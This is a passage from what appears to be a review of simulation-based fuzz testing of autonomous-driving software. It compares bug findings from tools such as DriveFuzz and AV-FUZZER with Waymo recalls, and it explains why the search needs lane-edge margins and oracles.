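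Searches in simulation can also find faults in other parts of the software. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports 34 bugs, ranging from sensing and perception to planning and actuation. Of these, 18 were in Autoware and 13 in Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program. Its developers traced the bugs by replaying recorded runs. Simulation studies report few of the build, installation and documentation problems that are common in the open-source records, because a search starts with software that already runs.

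The number of causes can't be compared across studies, because researchers sort failures at different levels of detail. *AV-FUZZER* (2020) sorts Apollo's simulated violations into five types. Garcia and colleagues' 13 root causes are kinds of coding mistake, and one of them accounts for 139 bugs. A test suite could find one bug from each of the 13 causes and still miss the other 486 bugs.

Waymo's recalls involved wrong responses to water, signs, cones and a school bus's lights, whereas most of the simulated failures were triggered by other road users. Searches mainly vary those road users' movements and score a run by how close the car comes to hitting one. A car that enters an empty closed lane may stay far from every other vehicle, so its safety margin would look large. To find this failure, a search needs a different margin, such as the distance to the edge of the closed lane, and an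 oracle that fails the car for crossing that edge.
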